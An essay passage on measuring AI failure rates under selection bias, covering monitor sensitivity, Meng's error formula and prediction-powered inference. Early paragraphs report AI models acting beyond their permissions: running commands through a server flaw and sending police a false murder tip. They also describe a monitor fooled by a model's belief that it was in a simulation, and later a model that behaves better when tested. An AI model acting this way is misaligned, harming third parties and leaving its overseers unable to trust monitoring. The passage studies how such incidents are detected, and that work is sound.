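Finding all four again is only weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. These four are also probably easier to find than most, since staff already knew about them. Anthropic also tested a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning. That monitor would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, which the company considered especially concerning. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The same faulty reasoning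 can therefore contribute to an incident and hide it from the monitor, in which case measuring sensitivity on known incidents overestimates it.

A random sample of ordinary size could not rule out a large number of incidents among the remaining 472 million transcripts. If staff read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, the upper limit by the rule of three would still be 472,000. Lowering that limit to 100 would require reading about 14 million transcripts, again without finding any. Staff could sample by risk score to focus on the transcripts most likely to contain incidents, but this would make the task manageable only if the score ranked nearly all incidents highly.

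A search that finds nothing may still have missed cases, so how reassuring it is depends on its sensitivity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations. The monitors found no case of a model escaping to reach outside resources in evaluations run inside the company's sandbox tooling, which is meant to isolate models from other systems. If monitors found no escapes in 100,000 transcripts from similar evaluations, the 3/(sn) limit would allow up to 6 escapes if they catch half of them, and up to 60 if they catch one in twenty.

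In October the company disclosed some less serious incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories, including exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this happened on July 18, when the model had been asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages.

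The report lists only the cases "identified to date", so it gives a minimum for the total. To estimate the total, we would need to know how many transcripts the company searched and what share of such cases its search catches. The list may also be less complete for recent months. The company did not discover the police tip until September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). If such delays are common, many actions from August and September could still have been undiscovered when the report came out on October 9. The four categories also describe only what the company found, so they can't show how varied the behaviour is.

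Anthropic has since built tools that blocked every case in the report when it tested them, as Bot Mutiny also notes. But someone had already noticed all of those cases, so the test doesn't show how many unnoticed ones the tools would block. In a harder test, one team would plant new cases without telling the people who build the monitors. If the monitors caught all of 60 planted cases, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that their sensitivity to cases of that kind is at least 95%. Their sensitivity could still be much lower for behaviour nobody had thought to plant.

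## When is a small random sample worth more than a correction?

A small random sample is worth more than a correction when the evaluator can still get outcomes for whichever units it draws and does not know precisely how selection depends on the outcome. In the ratings example, grading a random 400 of the 10,000 conversations would give a failure rate of about 10%, plus or minus 2.9 points. The 280 user ratings give 35.7% before correction and 30.3% after weighting by topic.

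### Quality, quantity and difficulty

Meng rewrites the bias formula from the first section as a product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between the outcome and whether a unit is observed, and measures the quality of the data. The second measures the quantity of data and depends only on f, the share of units observed. The third, σ, is the standard deviation of the outcome and measures the difficulty of the problem. If every conversation had the same outcome, σ would be zero and grading one would be enough. For a failure rate of 10%, σ is 0.3.

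In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance. Its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), where N is the population size, so here it is about 0.01.

| Data | Quality (ρ) | Quantity | Difficulty (σ) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 user ratings | 0.145 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 25.7 points |
| 280 random conversations | about 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.3 | about 1.8 points |
| 400 random conversations | about 0.01 | 4.9 | 0.3 | about 1.5 points |

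Nearly all the improvement comes from the first factor. More ratings would not have the same effect. If users rated ten times as often, they would rate every failure and 20% of successes, and 35.7% of the 2,800 ratings would still be bad.

The error of the 280 ratings is as large as we would expect from a random sample of about 1.4 conversations. Weighting by topic raises this equivalent sample size only to about 2.2. The usual effective sample size for the topic-weighted ratings is still 264 because it ignores any selection bias that remains, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out.

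The reported margin of error is no better a guide. According to *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), if the share of people who respond and the correlation stay fixed, the error, measured in reported standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size. The operator's estimate is 9 standard errors from the truth with 280 ratings, and would be 90 standard errors away with 28,000 ratings from a million conversations. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses Meng's three factors to analyse the same problem in vaccination surveys.

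Much weaker selection can also greatly reduce a sample's value. In the PRISM experiment from the first section, larger samples did not reduce the bias and made the 95% intervals less reliable. PRISM contains 68,371 chatbot replies that people rated from 1 to 100, and a record of which replies they chose over the alternatives. For *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker drew samples in which a chosen reply was about half as likely to appear as a rejected one. People had given chosen replies 81.7 on average and rejected ones 54.1, so the samples understated satisfaction. When the samples contained 5% of the replies, the correlation between a reply's rating and whether it was sampled had a magnitude of only 0.029. By Meng's formula, those roughly 3,400 ratings are worth only about 63 randomly sampled ones.

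Kawano and colleagues' selection rule depended only on which reply the person chose, and PRISM records that choice. An analyst who knew the rule could have removed the bias with inverse probability weighting. The experiment shows the bias that results when an analyst treats the sample as random.

### What the corrections are worth

We can compare the corrections in earlier sections by how many randomly sampled conversations would give an error or an interval of the same size.

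| Correction to the 280 ratings | Estimate or 95% interval | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by topic | 30.3% | about 2 |
| Assuming k is between 2 and 10 | 4% to 26% | about 30 |
| LLM judge as shadow variable, if its assumption holds | 3% to 17% | about 70 |
| Knowing that k is exactly 5 | 8% to 12% | about 700 |

As before, k is the rate at which users rate failures divided by the rate at which they rate successes. The last row shows that a correction can beat a random sample. The ratings include 100 failures, while 400 random conversations would include only about 40, so an operator who knew k exactly would do better with the ratings.

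But for the corrected estimate to be as precise as 400 random gradings, the standard error of k could be no more than about 11% of its value. Even if staff had graded all 10,000 conversations in an earlier month, the standard error would still be about 12%, because only 280 of those conversations had ratings. The operator would need two fully graded months, and users' habits would have to stay the same in the meantime.

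### Using predictions to sharpen a random sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a small set of human labels with a machine's predictions for every unit. The estimate is the average prediction over all units plus the average error (Y minus the prediction) on the labelled units.

The LLM judge in the earlier example flags 70% of failures and 10% of successes, or 16% of all conversations. In a random sample of 400 conversations, it misses 12 of the 40 failures and wrongly flags 36 of the 360 successes. It therefore overcounts failures by 24, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 16% − 6% = 10%.

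*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that this formula is identical to one survey statisticians published in 1976. It is also the doubly robust estimator from an earlier section, with the same propensity for every unit. For a random sample of n labels, its variance is roughly the variance of the prediction errors divided by n. If the predictions are good, their errors vary less than the outcomes do, so the estimate is more precise than one from the human labels alone.

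This judge is not accurate enough for PPI to help. Its errors vary more than the outcomes, because it raises 900 false alarms and there are only 1,000 failures. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), PPI helps when labels are scarce only if the variance of the predictions is less than twice their covariance with the outcome. Here the variance is 0.134 and twice the covariance is 0.108. A version called PPI++ corrects for this by multiplying the predictions by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the variance of the estimate. For this judge the best multiplier is about 0.4.

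| Estimate from 400 random conversations | Standard error | Equivalent number of human grades alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | 1.5 points | 400 |
| With the judge, PPI | 1.7 points | about 310 |
| With the judge, PPI++ | 1.3 points | about 530 |
| With a judge that flags 90% of failures and 2% of successes, PPI++ | 0.8 points | about 1,450 |

Kawano and colleagues found the same pattern in real benchmark data. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of question from a random 10% of the questions of each type. The typical error was 8.2 points without predictions. When they used a single older model's answers as the predictions, PPI raised the error to about 10.5 points. When they used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, a much better predictor, PPI lowered the error to 7.4 points. The tuned version of PPI did not raise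 the error with the weak predictors, and it matched PPI with the strong one.

An operator needs separate human labels for developing the judge and for measuring its errors, because the judge would look more accurate on the labels used to develop it than it is elsewhere. When Song and colleagues deliberately used the same labels for both, with data on American house prices, some of their 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time.

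An operator comparing two chatbots should calculate a separate correction for each. Mozer shows that a single correction, calculated from both groups' labels together, cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's average from the other's. If the judge overcounts failures by 6 points for one chatbot and 2 for the other, the estimated difference is still wrong by 4 points, however many labels there are.

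### Why predictions do not repair a selected sample

PPI measures the judge's errors on the labelled units and assumes that its average error is the same on the unlabelled ones. Song and colleagues state this as a requirement that the labels be missing completely at random (MCAR). In the ratings example, 100 of the 280 rated conversations are failures and the judge flags 88, so it undercounts failures by 4.3 points. Over all the conversations, it overcounts them by 6 points. PPI therefore raises the judge's estimate of the failure rate from 16% to 20.3%, when the true rate is 10%.

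The earlier shadow-variable calculation gave the correct 10% from the same counts because it kept the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate separate. PPI uses one average error, which depends on the mix of failures and successes.

In the PRISM experiment, the predictions came from a judge whose scores barely reflected what drove the selection. Those scores differed by about 5 points between chosen and rejected replies, while people's ratings differed by about 28, so PPI could have removed only about a fifth of the bias.

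Song and colleagues tested five kinds of PPI on the house-price data, along with an ordinary analysis of the labelled data alone. They made locations with high prices 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to be labelled, then estimated how price relates to income, night-time lights and road length. All six methods were biased, and the bias generally grew as the selection got stronger. Some estimates were close to the true values, but only by coincidence.

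### Adding randomness to an existing filter

An evaluator can keep a filter and still get a random sample by making some of the filter's decisions at random and recording the probabilities. The data are then missing at random (MAR) by design, and inverse probability weighting works.

Corbin and colleagues proposed this for the hospital alerts described in the first section, which advise clinicians against ordering tests with predictable results. The software would randomly withhold a small share of alerts, such as 5%, and clinicians would order those tests as usual. At 5%, each result from a test whose alert was withheld would count 20 times, and results of tests that never triggered an alert would count once.

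Corbin and colleagues simulated the system with 10,000 tests for each of three models, assuming that clinicians always followed the alerts. The weighted estimates recovered each model's true performance at every alert threshold they tried. Real clinicians would ignore some alerts, perhaps for reasons not in the patient's record. They advise treating the results of tests with ignored alerts as missing, so that only the software's random draw determines which results count.

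Withholding fewer alerts reduces the number of unnecessary tests that go ahead, but it makes the estimate noisier because each result gets more weight. An unnecessary blood test does little harm, but withholding an alert that prevents serious harm would be hard to justify.

Many AI evaluations can add randomness without withholding anything, for example by reviewing a random share of unflagged conversations. If 68 of a red team's 1,000 attack prompts worked, the team can keep all 68 and a random 5% of the 932 failures, or about 47, with each of those failures counting 20 times. It can then try about 115 prompts on a new model, instead of 1,000, and still estimate the success rate for the whole pool.

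The random part of a dataset must stay separate from the rest, or at least keep its own weights. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people's messages to an AI companion depend on something outside the current thread. Only 40 of 1,169 randomly sampled messages did (3.4%). Because 40 cases are too few to show how well a system handles such messages, the researchers searched for and added 364 more. Pooling the two sets would have given a rate of 26%. They took the rate only from the random sample and used the added messages to study how systems respond when a message depends on the past.

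### Where random sampling falls short

Random samples contain few cases of anything rare. One detector in *RealCompanion* caught 6 of the 40 messages that depended on the past, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, estimating its rate with a standard error of a quarter of the true rate takes about 16 cases, or about 160,000 conversations. Sampling by risk score, described in the previous section, can reduce that number if the score predicts the behaviour.

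Someone also has to be able to grade the conversations. A company may have deleted old logs or promised not to read them, and sometimes only the user knows whether the advice worked. The ten people in *RealCompanion* agreed to the release of their conversations, and a model rewrote every message to hide their identities. Two of the ten people wrote or received 73% of the messages. Random sampling makes the 3.4% a sound estimate for these ten people, but it doesn't justify applying the figure to other users.

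Graders may decline some of the conversations they are given, which brings the selection problem back on a smaller scale. Suppose they decline 40 of the 400 and find 36 failures among the rest. The failure rate in the sample is then between 9% and 19%, depending on how many of the 40 are failures. This is much narrower than the range from the ratings, 1% to 98.2%, but the graders should still record why they declined.

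Random sampling also cannot make test runs represent real use. If a model recognises tests and behaves more carefully in them, it might fail in 2% of test runs and 10% of real conversations. A random sample of 400 test runs would estimate the failure rate at about 2%, plus or minus 1.4 points. Weighting would not help, because the test affects both how the model behaves and which behaviour the evaluator sees. The evaluator has to sample real conversations to estimate the failure rate in real use.

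### When to keep the correction

A selected dataset can be more accurate than a small sample if it covers most of the population. Meng compares records that cover 80% of a population with a survey that invites 1% and gets a 60% response rate. If responding to the survey and appearing in the records are equally correlated with the outcome, the survey's error is about 26 times as large as the records' error. The records are less accurate only if their correlation with the outcome is more than about 26 times the survey's, or about 13 times if they cover half the population.

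Bounds need no new grading, so they are a better choice than a random sample when they already answer the question, as they can when few outcomes are missing. Weighting is enough when the evaluator set the selection probabilities. If nobody can obtain the missing outcomes, because the logs are gone or the company has retired the model, a correction or bounds may be the only options.

The operator can often use both kinds of data. Kawano and colleagues suggest combining flagged conversations with a probability sample to guard against bias in the flagged ones. In the ratings example, staff could accept the 280 ratings as they are and draw their 400 conversations from the 9,720 unrated ones. They would find about 37 failures, which implies 900 among the unrated conversations and 1,000 in total. If users and staff judge failures by the same standard, the standard error falls from 1.5 points to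 1.4, so using the 280 ratings saves staff about 50 gradings.
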